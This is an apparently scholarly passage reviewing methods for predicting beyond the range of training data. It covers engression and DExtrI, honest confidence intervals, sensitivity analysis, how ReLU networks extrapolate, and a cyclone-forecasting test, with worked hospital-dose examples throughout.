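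Shen and Meinshausen consider the straight line a useful fallback. Least squares cannot distinguish between the many quadratics that pass through two points, so its error can be arbitrarily large. The comparison puts least squares at a disadvantage, though, because data at a third dose would let it recover the true quadratic.

If the noise enters first, engression can estimate all three coefficients of the quadratic from two doses, because the spread supplies the missing information. The guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many patients.

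### Interactions from single-drug records

Noise that enters before the curve can also reveal how two drugs interact, even if no patient has taken both. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, use this in a method called DExtrI. Their model is

$$Y=\sum_j f_j(X_j)+\sum_k g_k\big(\beta_k^\top X+h_k(\varepsilon)\big).$$

The first sum is additive. Each term in the second applies a curve to a weighted sum of the doses plus noise, so the drugs interact if the curve is not a straight line.

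If $Y=\exp(x_1+x_2+\varepsilon)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the doses of two drugs and ε is standard normal, then the median response is 1 with no drug and 2.72 with one unit of either drug alone. If the drugs' effects on the median were additive, one unit of each would give 2.72 + 2.72 − 1 = 4.44, but the true median is 7.39.

The single-drug records are enough to find the median response to both drugs together. One unit of the second drug raises the median to 2.72, which is also the 84th percentile among untreated patients. In this model, one unit of the drug therefore has the same effect as one standard deviation of noise. Among patients who take one unit of the first drug, the 84th percentile is 7.39, so the median response to one unit of each drug must also be 7.39.

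For the full model, Šola and colleagues prove that single-drug data determine the distribution of responses to every combination of doses within the ranges tested separately. They need several conditions:

- The interaction part must increase with ε.
- Each $h_k$ must be unbounded in both directions, and no two of them may be proportional or grow at the same rate.
- Each interaction must involve at least two drugs, and no two interactions may involve the same set.
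- All the functions must be analytic, and each $g_k$ must be a sum of exponentials multiplied by polynomials, without being a polynomial itself.

The product $x_1x_2$, the interaction that an additive model cannot represent, equals $\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$, so the last condition excludes it. The neural networks in DExtrI do not enforce all of these conditions.

Single-drug records cannot be used to test the assumption that the second drug acts through the same channel as the differences between patients. The records would look the same if the median responses were additive and the noise varied more at higher doses. In that case, the median response to both drugs in the example would be 4.44.

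Šola and colleagues tested DExtrI on two large screens of cancer drugs, training it on single drugs and predicting combinations. The first screen covered 38 drugs, with 11,856 single-drug measurements for training and 358,560 combination measurements for testing. DExtrI's mean squared error was 1.05, compared with 1.48 for engression, 1.68 for an additive neural network and 2.52 for an ordinary neural network. These errors are in units of the variance of the single-drug responses, so DExtrI's typical error was still about one standard deviation. Allowing for interactions did not help on the second screen, which had 101 drugs and over a million single-drug measurements. The additive network did best there (0.73), ahead of the ordinary network (0.81) and DExtrI (0.82).

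Another test used the settings of neural networks, such as those that control training. Researchers often vary one setting at a time, although the best value for one may depend on the others. From 39 such runs per task, DExtrI predicted the networks' error rates when five settings varied together. Its predictions had the lowest error on seven of eight tasks, although on one of those seven it barely beat engression (1.302 against 1.304).

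Šola and colleagues also trained models on six ordinary data sets, using only examples in which at most one input was far from its usual value. DExtrI had the lowest average error in all 18 comparisons. In the most extreme comparison, on gas turbine data, its error was 1.28, compared with 7.48 for the ordinary network and 36 for engression. Because the training examples lay near the axes rather than exactly on them, they could contain some direct evidence of interactions.

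### Matching tails, and outcomes on a circle

Progression, the method in which Buriticá and Engelke continue a nearly straight relation after a change of scale, does not require the noise to enter first. It relies on the tails of the separate distributions of X and Y. Suppose X is a dose and Y is the response. If the response always rises with the dose and there is no noise, the dose that one patient in a thousand exceeds produces the response that one patient in a thousand exceeds. If the share of patients above dose x falls as $x^{-2}$ and the share above response y falls as $y^{-1}$, setting the two shares equal gives y = x². Standard statistical methods can extend both tails beyond the data, and matching the extended tails in the same way extends the curve.

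To allow for noise, Buriticá and Engelke convert both variables to a Laplace distribution, whose tails are exponential. They assume that the median of the converted response Y\* at a large converted dose x\* is approximately

$$a\,x^*+b\,(x^*)^\beta,\qquad -1\le a\le 1,\quad 0\le\beta<1.$$

In practice they set β to zero and fit a straight line. The approximation holds for many models in which noise enters before the curve is applied as well as after, as long as extreme noise values are not much more common than extreme signal values.

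Their guarantee concerns the relative error, so the absolute error can still grow. A 1% relative error on a true median of 1,000 is an error of 10. The theorem also requires X and Y to have no upper limit, so it does not apply to a hospital whose doses stop at 1. Where it does apply, the user must assume that the tails and the straight line continue the pattern seen in the largest observations, because the sample has no more extreme data to test this.

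Buriticá and Engelke compared progression, their own method, with engression on square-root, quadratic and cubic curves, using 1,000 observations with noise added to the output. Both methods adapted to the shape of each curve, whereas a local linear forest predicted straight lines. Engression seemed to underestimate the slope of the cubic, and progression overestimated the quadratic. In a test with two additive inputs, progression did best under all three kinds of shift. In another with five inputs, two of which interacted, engression did best when the mean of an input shifted. Engression's assumption that noise is added to the input was false in all of these simulations, so its success there does not depend on the theorem. Buriticá and Engelke expect engression to be more effective than progression when that assumption holds.

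*ANGLE* (Pathak, Roy and Chakraborty, 2026) extends engression to outcomes that are angles, such as wind directions. It measures distance on the circle because an ordinary loss would treat 359° and 1° as far apart. Its extrapolation theorem allows noise to enter before or after the function g is applied, but assumes that g is analytic. The guarantee therefore comes from the identity theorem, which is sensitive to small errors, rather than from the spread of the responses.

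Pathak and colleagues trained the method on two simulated curves. They trained on inputs up to 2 and predicted up to 5 for the first, and trained on inputs up to 1.5 and predicted up to 3 for the second. The predicted mean direction followed the true one beyond the data, where a kernel method levelled off. They judged these fits by eye, so the test does not show how large the errors were.

### Shifts in a hidden representation

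Some treatments have no natural dose. Biologists can switch off single genes in a cell and measure the activity of thousands of others, but there are far too many pairs of genes to test them all. To predict untested combinations, von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, assume that

$$X=f(Z+Wa).$$

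Here X is the set of measurements, and the vector a shows which genes the biologists switched off. Z is the natural variation in the cell's hidden state, and each column of W is the shift in that state caused by switching off one gene. The unknown function f turns the hidden state into measurements. With only one hidden variable and one measurement, this is the pre-additive noise model again, with Z as the noise and Wa as the dose.

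Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that Z is normally distributed, that f is smooth and invertible, and that the number of hidden variables is known. The training experiments must also shift the hidden state in every direction. Under these conditions, the data determine the hidden states and the observed shifts up to a rotation or reflection. This ambiguity does not affect predictions, because rotating two shifts and then adding them gives the same result as rotating their sum.

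The data therefore determine the whole distribution of measurements for any new experiment whose label, taken relative to a reference such as untreated cells, is a weighted sum of the observed labels. If experiments on untreated cells and on three single genes meet the conditions, they determine the effect of switching off any two of those genes together, but not the effect of switching off a fourth.

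Knowing the hidden representation perfectly may not help predict the effect of switching off a new gene. In one example, switching off genes 1, 2 and 3 shifts two hidden variables by (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Experiments on the first two genes reveal the whole representation, but they don't show that switching off gene 3 would have the same effect as switching off the other two together. Biologists would need other knowledge of how gene 3 resembles the first two.

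Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that the data determine the representation even if the shifts are not additive. Only the prediction for new combinations assumes additivity, so experiments on single genes cannot test that assumption. Two genes could interact in the hidden space, just as two drugs can in the original table. The theorem also covers any multiple of an observed shift, because a normal distribution is unbounded. But in a real sample, a prediction for a shift of ten standard deviations would depend on f in a region that no measured cell had reached.

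Von Kügelgen and colleagues estimated the model by training an autoencoder, a network that encodes measurements as hidden variables and decodes them again, with the same kind of loss as engression. In simulations, it accurately predicted new combinations that the theorem covers. On real data from gene experiments, it did better than earlier deep-learning methods but only about as well as a linear version of itself, so these data give little reason to prefer a nonlinear f.

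*Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation* (Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2023) adds an outcome that depends nonlinearly on the hidden variables. The goal is to predict how this outcome responds to actions outside the training range, which is impossible if the actions can affect the hidden variables in any continuous way. The paper therefore assumes that the actions affect the hidden variables linearly and that the remaining variation in those variables is unbounded.

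For example, suppose a hormone's hidden level is a + V, where a is the strength of a treatment and V is standard normal. The old treatments had strengths between 0 and 1. At a strength of 3, the level would usually be between 1 and 5. Some patients on the old treatments had levels in that range, though few had levels near 5, so the records show how the outcome depends on the level. Averaging over V then gives the mean outcome at strength 3. The old records can show that the treatment's effect on the level is linear for strengths between 0 and 1, but not that it is still linear at a strength of 3.

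A few samples from the new conditions can replace some of this knowledge about the actions. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the learner has only a few unlabelled test samples, possibly just one, outside the training support. In the paper's model, some hidden variables keep the same distribution while others shift. The paper also assumes a principle of minimal change, which favours the explanation of a new sample that needs the smallest shift.

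Suppose a scan's two readings depend on the patient's disease and the scanner's brightness, s. In training, s is between 1 and 2, the first disease gives readings (s, s), and the second gives (s, 2s). A new scanner produces the readings (2.5, 2.5). The first disease explains them if its pattern continues to a brightness of 2.5. The second could also explain them if its readings bent sharply outside the training range and reached (2.5, 2.5) at a brightness of 4. Assuming minimal change in brightness favours the first disease, because 2.5 is closer to the training range than 4 is.

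Kong and colleagues prove that a single new sample can be enough, under conditions that relate the size of the shift to the smoothness of the surface the samples lie on. If the second disease's readings cannot bend sharply enough to produce the new scan, that disease cannot explain it. But the old scans do not show how sharply the readings can bend at a new brightness, and one unlabelled scan does not show how far the brightness has shifted.

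## What a restriction costs in bias and saves in variance

A hospital that predicts beyond its records has to choose a function class, and every choice leads to some kind of error. A small class may exclude the true function, while a large one may contain several functions that fit the records equally well but predict differently beyond them. Even when the records determine a single prediction in a large class, it may depend on coefficients that can't be estimated accurately from a hundred patients.

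To compare these errors at a new dose $x_0$, take the functions in F that fit the training distribution best. Their values at $x_0$ range from l to u, with midpoint m. With unlimited data the hospital would predict m, and with a real sample it predicts $\hat f(x_0)$. By the triangle inequality,

$$|\hat f(x_0)-f(x_0)|\ \le\ \underbrace{\operatorname{dist}\big(f(x_0),[l,u]\big)}_{\text{misspecification bias}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12(u-l)}_{\text{ambiguity}}+\underbrace{|\hat f(x_0)-m|}_{\text{sampling error}}.$$

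Suppose doctors assign doses between 0 and 1 at random, and the true mean response to dose x is $2x+0.2x^2$. The hospital wants to predict the mean response to a dose of 3, which is 7.8. At dose 1 the mean response is 2.2 and the slope is 2.4. Let F allow any smooth shape up to dose 1 and a curvature (second derivative) of at most M in absolute value beyond it. With unlimited data, the possible answers at dose 3 range from 7 − 2M to 7 + 2M.

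| Curvature limit M | Possible answers at dose 3 | Misspecification bias | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (straight tail) | 7 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 6.6 to 7.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 6.2 to 7.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 5 to 9 | 0 | 2 |
| none | anything | 0 | unlimited |

The true curvature is 0.4. Raising the class's curvature limit toward that value reduces bias and increases ambiguity by the same amount. Once the limit reaches 0.4, no bias remains, and raising it further only increases ambiguity.

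*Let Time Tell* (2026), a paper on interrupted time series, calls the full width u − l the extrapolation uncertainty of a function class and compares classes on a scale from Shen and Meinshausen. On this scale, linear functions have zero width, functions known only to be increasing have infinite width, and functions with a slope limit fall in between.

### A line, a quadratic and a cubic

Polynomials of a fixed degree have no ambiguity, so enlarging the class only reduces bias and increases sampling error. Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with evenly spread doses, and the noise in each response has a standard deviation of 0.1.

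The straight line closest to $x^2$ on $[0,1]$ is $x - \tfrac16$. The best line for the true curve is therefore $2.2x - 0.033$, which misses the curve by $0.2(x^2-x+\tfrac16)$. Inside the support, the error is never more than 0.033, and its root-mean-square size is 0.015, about a seventh of the noise. At dose 3, the line gives 6.57 instead of 7.8, an error of 1.23, or 83 times the root-mean-square error inside the support.

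The variance of a least-squares polynomial of degree d, fitted to n patients with noise variance σ², is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{d}(2k+1)\,P_k(2x-1)^2,$$

where the $P_k$ are the Legendre polynomials. Like the Chebyshev polynomials, they stay between −1 and 1 on the support and grow quickly beyond it. At dose 3 the first four are 1, 5, 37 and 305. Averaged over the support, the variance is just σ²(d + 1)/n. The table combines bias and variance into a root-mean-square error.

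| Fitted curve | Error inside the support | Bias at dose 3 | Standard deviation at dose 3 | Error at dose 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.021 | −1.23 | 0.09 | 1.24 |
| Quadratic | 0.017 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Cubic | 0.020 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

Inside the support, the three curves predict held-out patients about equally well. At dose 3, the cubic is nearly ten times worse than the quadratic, although both classes contain the true function. Each further degree multiplies the standard deviation by about ten. The same noise amplification makes analytic continuation unstable.

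Other classes behave similarly. *Optimal Extrapolation Bounds for Sparse Fourier Sums* (2026) considers signals made of at most k waves of unknown frequency. If the true and fitted signals both have this form, the total squared error in strips of width δ on either side of the interval $[-1,1]$ is at most $(1+k\sqrt\delta)\,e^{O(k\sqrt\delta)}$ times the mean squared error on the interval, for δ up to 1. Allowing more waves therefore loosens the bound exponentially.

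### When the wrong line is the better bet

With 100 patients, the quadratic predicts better than the line at dose 3, but with fewer patients it may not. The line's bias is 1.23 regardless of the number of patients n, while the quadratic's standard deviation is 8.3/√n. The two errors are equal at n = 45. Below that, the line gives the hospital better predictions, even though the hospital knows the line is wrong.

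The same threshold applies at nearly every other dose. The line's bias at x is the true coefficient of $x^2$ multiplied by $x^2-x+\tfrac16$, and the quadratic's additional standard deviation is the standard error of that coefficient multiplied by the same expression. The expression cancels when the two are compared, so the line has the lower expected squared error whenever the coefficient is smaller than its standard error. Here that standard error is about 1.34/√n, which equals 0.2 at n = 45.

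Hjort (2026), in *Estimation in moderately misspecified models*, proves that this holds in large samples for any smooth parametric model with one extra parameter, whatever quantity the user wants to estimate. (Hjort's own calculation for a line and a quadratic leaves out the uncertainty in the intercept. It would put the threshold at 20 patients instead of 45.)

Such a small coefficient is hard to detect. At the threshold, a standard test at the 5% level detects the curvature only 17% of the time. With 100 patients, when the quadratic is already clearly better, the test detects the curvature only about 32% of the time.

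The hospital cannot subtract the line's bias and keep its small variance, because it has to estimate the bias from the same records. Subtracting this estimate from the line's prediction gives the quadratic's prediction, with the quadratic's larger variance. Hjort shows that, in large samples, this happens in general.

With 45 patients, the line's usual 95% confidence interval at dose 3 is about 6.57 ± 0.26, but the true mean of 7.8 is more than nine standard errors from its centre. The line's point prediction is as good as the quadratic's, but its interval makes that prediction look far more accurate than it is. Hjort suggests that in such cases one might report the simple model's prediction with an interval based on the larger model.

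The hospital could also restrict the curve only where it has no data, by fitting a quadratic up to dose 1 and, like NILE, continuing it as a straight line. The prediction at dose 3 then has a bias of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 3.03/√n.

| Error at dose 3 | n = 20 | n = 45 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Quadratic with a straight tail | 1.05 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
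| Quadratic | 1.86 | 1.24 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Cubic | 18.1 | 12.1 | 8.1 | 2.6 | 0.81 |

With between about 10 and 93 patients, the straight tail is the best of the four, even though it is also wrong. The hospital could not calculate this table from its records, because the biases depend on the true curve beyond dose 1.

### Choosing a model for one prediction

If the larger model has two or more extra coefficients, the best choice of model depends on the dose. The cubic has two more coefficients than the line, and it beats the line at dose 1 with more than 108 patients, but at dose 3 only with more than 4,300.

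Claeskens and Hjort (2026), in *Focused Information Criteria*, review a method that chooses a model for one particular target, such as the mean response to a given dose. For each candidate model it estimates the squared bias and the variance of the target and adds them:

$$\max(\hat b^2-\hat\tau^2,\,0)+\hat v.$$

Here $\hat b$ is the estimated bias, $\hat\tau^2$ the variance of that estimate, and $\hat v$ the variance of the prediction. Subtracting $\hat\tau^2$ corrects for the noise in $\hat b$, which makes $\hat b^2$ too large on average.

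Claeskens and Hjort applied the method to 691 people with type 1 diabetes, comparing 32 models of the risk of serious eye disease. For men with relatively high body-mass index and pulse rate, the best model depended on whether they had swelling of the retina or protein in the urine. For those with only protein in the urine, the 32 models' estimates of the risk ranged from 11% to 34%. Akaike's criterion, a standard one, selected a single model for everyone.

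The method measures bias against the largest candidate model, so it cannot detect an error that all the candidates share. Far outside the data, that shared error may be the largest one. Even when the largest model is right, the estimated bias is noisy. With 100 patients, the method would choose the quadratic over the line only about half the time.

One can also combine the two predictions instead of choosing between them. Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023), in *Adapting to Misspecification*, consider a restricted estimate that is precise but possibly biased and an unrestricted one that is noisy but unbiased. Their example is the effect of an additional newspaper on voter turnout in American counties. The restricted estimate was 0.26 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09, and the unrestricted one was 0.43, with a standard error of 0.14.

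A conventional test finds no significant difference between the two estimates, so a researcher relying on it would use 0.26. Armstrong and colleagues instead move the unrestricted estimate towards the restricted one by a limited amount, which gives about 0.36. The mean squared error of this compromise is at most 46% above that of an oracle given the size of the bias, while testing first can lead to an error 118% above the oracle's.

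The compromise is harder when the two estimates differ greatly in precision. In the newspaper example, the restricted estimate's variance was 41% of the unrestricted estimate's, but at dose 3 the line's variance is about 1% of the quadratic's. Armstrong and colleagues advise extra care in such cases. Their method must also start from an unbiased estimate, and none exists at dose 3 if F contains every continuous function.

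### Penalizing extrapolation

*Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (Arbour, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) describes the same choice in terms of weights. Many methods predict with a weighted sum of the training responses. A random forest uses only non-negative weights, so its predictions stay within the range of those responses, while least squares can use negative weights. If the hospital had only the mean responses at doses 0 and 1, a straight line through them would predict the response at dose 3 as 3 times the mean at dose 1 minus 2 times the mean at dose 0.

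With evenly spread doses, the line's prediction at dose 3 gives negative weight to every patient whose dose is below 0.47. These negative weights make up 43% of the total absolute weight. Arbour and colleagues call this share the negative influence and use it to measure how far an estimate depends on extrapolation, which they define by the weights rather than the support.

Negative weights rely on the assumed model. If the true function μ is linear and passes through the origin, then μ(−x) = −μ(x), so a negative weight on a patient at x works like a positive weight on an imaginary patient at −x. If μ contains a term such as $x^2$, this equality fails, and the resulting error is proportional to μ(x) + μ(−x).

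Forbidding negative weights causes another error. Non-negative weights that add up to 1 can only average the old doses, and no average of doses up to 1 equals 3. The best the hospital could do is put all the weight on dose 1 and predict 2.2, which is 5.6 too low, whereas the wrong straight line missed by only 1.23.

Arbour and colleagues therefore penalize negative weights instead of forbidding them. For training inputs $X_i$ and a target $x^*$, they choose the weights that minimize

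$$\Big\|\sum_i w_iX_i-x^*\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i w_i^2+\gamma\sum_{i:\,w_i<0}|w_i|\,\|X_i\|^\alpha.$$

The first term measures the imbalance between the weighted training inputs and the target. The second limits the variance, and the third penalizes reliance on the model. Choosing a larger α means assuming smoother departures from linearity. The paper calls this a "bias-bias-variance" tradeoff. With γ = 0, negative weights carry no extra penalty, and as γ grows, the method approaches one that forbids them.

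They tested the method on simulated data with ten training points, two inputs and a target outside the convex hull of the points. When the true function was linear, the error rose steadily with γ, so any penalty on extrapolation made the prediction worse. When the true function was $2X_1^2+X_2+X_1X_2$, the error fell and then rose as γ increased, so an intermediate penalty worked best.

This example illustrates the tradeoff clearly, but it uses only one arrangement of ten points. A user with real data cannot find the lowest point of such a curve without knowing the true response at the target. Arbour and colleagues leave open the question of when an intermediate penalty provably beats both extremes. They recommend trying a range of γ and reporting how the estimate changes.

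Arbour and colleagues varied the penalty using data from a trial of two treatments for opioid addiction, methadone and buprenorphine. They wanted to estimate the difference in relapse rates for Hispanic women with a history of amphetamine and benzodiazepine use, but the trial had too few of these women among its 1,271 participants. The estimates matched those from linear regression when the penalty was small. As it increased, they moved towards zero and sometimes changed from favouring methadone to favouring buprenorphine. Arbour and colleagues conclude that readers should treat any estimate for these women with caution, and that a credible one requires more representative trial data.

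### Intervals that allow for the worst bias

An ordinary confidence interval allows for sampling error only. Armstrong and Kolesár (2015), in *Optimal inference in a class of regression models*, widen it to allow for bias as well. The user specifies a convex function class, for example one with a limit on slope or curvature, and calculates the largest bias B that the estimate could have for any function in it. If s is the standard deviation of the estimate, the interval is

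$$\text{estimate}\ \pm\ s\cdot\mathrm{cv}(B/s),$$

where cv(t) is the number that the absolute value of a normal variable with mean t and variance 1 stays below 95% of the time.

The half-length is the usual 1.96s when B = 0 and 2.18s when B is half of s. Armstrong and Kolesár (2016), in *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression*, recommend the multiplier 2.18 for a common type of problem inside or at the edge of the data. For large B the half-length is close to B + 1.645s, which is less than B + 1.96s because the bias cannot be in both directions at once.

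With 100 patients, the quadratic with a straight tail has s = 0.30. If the hospital knows that the curvature beyond dose 1 is at most 0.4, the straight tail is wrong by at most 0.8 at dose 3. When the error is that large, the ordinary interval, with a half-length of 0.59, contains the true mean only about 25% of the time, while the wider interval, with a half-length of 1.30, contains it 95% of the time. The wider interval is still shorter than the one from the full quadratic, which has a half-length of 1.63.

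Statisticians call an interval *honest* if its coverage holds for every function in the class. Data from more patients would shorten this interval, but its half-length would never fall below 0.8, the ambiguity at M = 0.4. Inside the support, the hospital can instead reduce the bias as the sample grows by averaging over a narrower range of doses.

Freeman (2026), in *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals*, calculates how this limits the values an interval can rule out. The estimate can be B away from the truth, and the interval extends at least B beyond the estimate, so it may fail to exclude values up to 2B from the truth. In the example, the interval would still run from 6.2 to 7.8 with unlimited patients. The truth is 7.8, so the hospital can never rule out 6.2, which is 1.6 away. Freeman calls the range within 2B of the truth the "dead zone" and proves that every honest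 method has it. He recommends reporting its half-width, 2B, next to the interval.

### Why the data cannot supply the bound

Letting the records determine how much curvature to allow for can make the reported interval unreliable. Suppose the hospital tests for curvature, reports the line's interval if it finds none, and otherwise reports the quadratic's. With 100 patients, the test misses the curvature about 68% of the time, and the line's interval then almost never contains the truth. Overall, the reported 95% interval contains the truth about 29% of the time.

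More refined procedures face the same obstacle. Suppose one function is flat and another has a bump as steep as the class allows, but so small that it can seldom be detected in the data. An honest interval for the height at the bump must usually contain both functions' values there, even if the true function is flat. Armstrong and Kolesár calculate that, for the mean response at a point under a slope limit, their fixed-length interval is 95.6% efficient when the function is constant. A method designed to give the shortest possible interval for that constant function, while remaining honest for the whole class, could therefore shorten the interval by only about 4%.

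Low had proved a related result in 1997. Patschkowski and Rohde (2016) explain in *Locally Adaptive Confidence Bands* that honest intervals for a probability density at a point cannot be shorter on average than the roughest density in the class requires. A point estimate, however, can adapt to the smoothness of the density. A method may therefore predict more accurately when the truth is smooth, even though we cannot show that it has done so.

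Stronger assumptions can avoid the problem. Armstrong and Kolesár mention shape restrictions, such as requiring the function to increase, and self-similarity, which roughly means that one can infer a function's roughness at fine scales from its roughness at the coarser scales visible in the data. Another option is to require 95% coverage only on average over many points.

All of this concerns curvature at doses where the hospital has data. For doses above 1, the hospital could take its limit on curvature from the old doses, as Pfister and Bühlmann do. But it would still have to estimate the most extreme curvature at the old doses, and it could miss a sharp bend over a very short range.

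Armstrong and Kolesár conclude that the user must choose the smoothness limit in advance and recommend showing results for a range of plausible limits.

### Sensitivity analysis

Economists have developed this advice furthest for policy studies. Suppose one region introduces a policy and another does not. To estimate the policy's effect, researchers need to know how the gap in outcomes between the regions would have changed without it. They usually assume the gap would have stayed the same (*parallel trends*), but after the policy begins, they have no data on the first region without it.

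Rambachan and Roth replaced this assumption with a limit on how badly it can fail. In one version, a number M limits how far the gap may depart from its earlier linear trend. According to *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026), M = 0 continues the earlier trend as a straight line and gives a single answer, while M > 0 gives a range. In another version, which *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) describes, the later violation can be at most $\bar M$ times the largest violation before the policy.

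The researcher then raises the limit until the conclusion fails, at a point called the *breakdown value*. In *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), a study of Google and Reddit, the effect on the number of comments per day remained statistically significant up to $\bar M=0.30$, so a later violation a third as large as the biggest earlier one would be enough to undermine it. The effect on the number of people commenting remained significant up to 0.50. If two assumptions are in doubt, the researcher can vary both and plot the combinations at which the conclusion fails. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) calls this the breakdown frontier.

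Researchers disagree about how much to assume. Some prefer to assume little and accept a wide interval. An honest interval is valid for every function in its class, and a wide one shows how little can be concluded from the data. But the limit that defines the class may be wrong, and a cautious limit can make the interval too wide to guide any decision.

Others prefer a definite model. It gives an answer precise enough to act on, and it can be more accurate than a larger model even when it is wrong, as the line was with fewer than 45 patients. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* defends a single answer when a polynomial trend is credible, and recommends Rambachan and Roth's ranges when the fit to the earlier data suggests otherwise. It measures that fit partly by R², the share of variation that the trend explains. But a good fit is weak evidence that the trend is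 credible. In the hospital example, the line explains 97.5% of the variation in the responses and the quadratic 97.6%, yet at dose 3 the best line misses by 1.23.

Sensitivity analysis lets both groups see which assumption a decision depends on. Suppose a dose of 3 is worth giving only if the mean response is above 6. With ample data up to dose 1, the possible answers are 7 ± 2M, so the dose is worth giving for any M below 0.5. The curvature up to dose 1 is 0.4, so this conclusion would hold even if the response bent downwards slightly more sharply than it has been bending upwards. If the response levelled off steadily between doses 1 and 2, however, the curvature there would be 2.4 and the response at dose 3 would be only 3.4. The hospital therefore needs to find out whether the drug's effect levels off soon after dose 1, but it cannot learn this from its records.

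## What neural networks assume outside their data, and whether data can choose the assumption

If the hospital trained a neural network on its records, the network would give a prediction for a dose of 3, or of 1,000, even if nobody had chosen a curvature limit or a straight tail. The network's design and training would determine how its predictions continue beyond the recorded doses.

The simplest networks add up many small units. With one input and one layer of units, the prediction is

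$$\hat f(x)=c+\sum_j a_j\,\max(0,\;w_jx+b_j).$$

The function max(0, z), called a ReLU, is one of the most common building blocks of neural networks. Each unit is zero on one side of a kink at $-b_j/w_j$ and a straight line on the other. With enough kinks between doses 0 and 1, the sum can follow any continuous curve there as closely as we like. Above the last kink, the sum is a straight line.

The last kink could lie far beyond the data, so this alone does not show what happens at a dose of 1.5. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves a more precise result for two-layer ReLU networks. Along the ray of points tv from the origin in any direction v, the slope of the prediction approaches a constant as t grows, and it is within ε of that constant once t is of order 1/ε. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and infinitely small training steps. In the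 paper's experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, predictions became almost perfectly straight just outside the training range ($R^2$ above 0.99).

A ReLU network therefore makes nearly the same assumption as NILE, although NILE's users make it knowingly. As expected, the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. With suitable settings, they extrapolated the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which has corners but is linear along every ray from the origin.

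Even if the true function is linear, the network may continue along the wrong line. Xu and colleagues prove that the predictions converge to the true linear function if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when one input was constant or when some inputs had only one sign. Linear regression doesn't need inputs in every direction, and can find the line 2x from doses between 0 and 1, which cover only the positive direction. The hospital could meet the network's stricter condition by subtracting the midpoint of each range from its doses and responses, so that both take negative as well as positive values.

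Networks with other activation functions extrapolate differently. A tanh unit levels off in both directions, so far from the data a tanh network becomes nearly constant, like a random forest. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolated well when their activation function resembled the target function. Tanh networks could extrapolate a tanh curve if the training range was wide enough. Two-layer networks with quadratic units could extrapolate a quadratic, but four-layer ones could not, because squaring a square produces higher powers.

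A designer can build a task's nonlinear step into the network's architecture, so that the ReLU parts only have to learn a linear function. For example, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route to each town on a map repeatedly adds the length of each road leading to the town to the distance of the town it comes from, then takes the minimum. If the architecture already takes the minimum, the ReLU parts only have to learn addition, which is linear. Xu and colleagues showed that graph neural networks designed this way could predict well on larger graphs and with longer edges than any in training, but the designer had to know which nonlinear step the task required.

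### Ten random starts

Two networks with the same design and the same training data can also make different predictions outside that data. Training starts from random weights and changes each weight according to how it affects the error on the training data. Suppose one unit is a·max(0, x − 1.2). It is zero at every dose in the records, so changing its weights doesn't affect the training error, and training leaves them at their random starting values. If the other units compute 2x exactly, the prediction at dose 3 is 6.9 if a started at 0.5 and 5.1 if it started at −0.5.

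*From inverse problems to neural operators* reports training ten networks, each starting from different random weights, to learn the same one-input function from noiseless data. Their predictions agreed inside the training region but tended to differ outside it. The same happened with training regions of two other sizes.

Disagreement between random starts is a useful warning that the data have not determined the prediction, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they have. Ten ReLU networks trained on a quadratic could all continue along nearly the same straight line and be wrong, just as random forests agree on a constant. In the example above, penalizing large weights would shrink a towards zero and bring the networks together at 6, because the penalty favours a straight continuation. That continuation is right only if the response is straight.

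### A weather model without strong cyclones

Weather forecasting offers a more realistic test because researchers can remove the strongest storms from a model's training data and then see how well it forecasts them. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) does this with FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the global atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats that step to make longer forecasts.

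The full training data covered 1979 to 2015. They removed from one copy every sample in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so this removed roughly the cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, in samples that made up a quarter of the data. As a control, they removed the same amount of data at random from another copy but kept all the strong cyclones. They trained five networks on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, starting each forecast from 51 slightly different initial conditions.

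The networks trained on the full data and those trained on the control data forecast the cyclones fairly well, although they underestimated the cyclones' strength. The networks trained without strong cyclones did not forecast them well. In their forecasts, intensification slowed sharply near 988 hectopascals, and the pressure barely fell below 980, while a Category 5 cyclone in these data has a pressure below 970. When a forecast started from a cyclone already stronger than any in training, these networks predicted that it would weaken.

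The networks trained without strong cyclones missed every Category 5 cyclone, but standard accuracy scores did not reveal this. These networks were about as good as the others at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones, and even the paths of the strong ones, so someone choosing between the networks by average score would have had no reason to avoid them.

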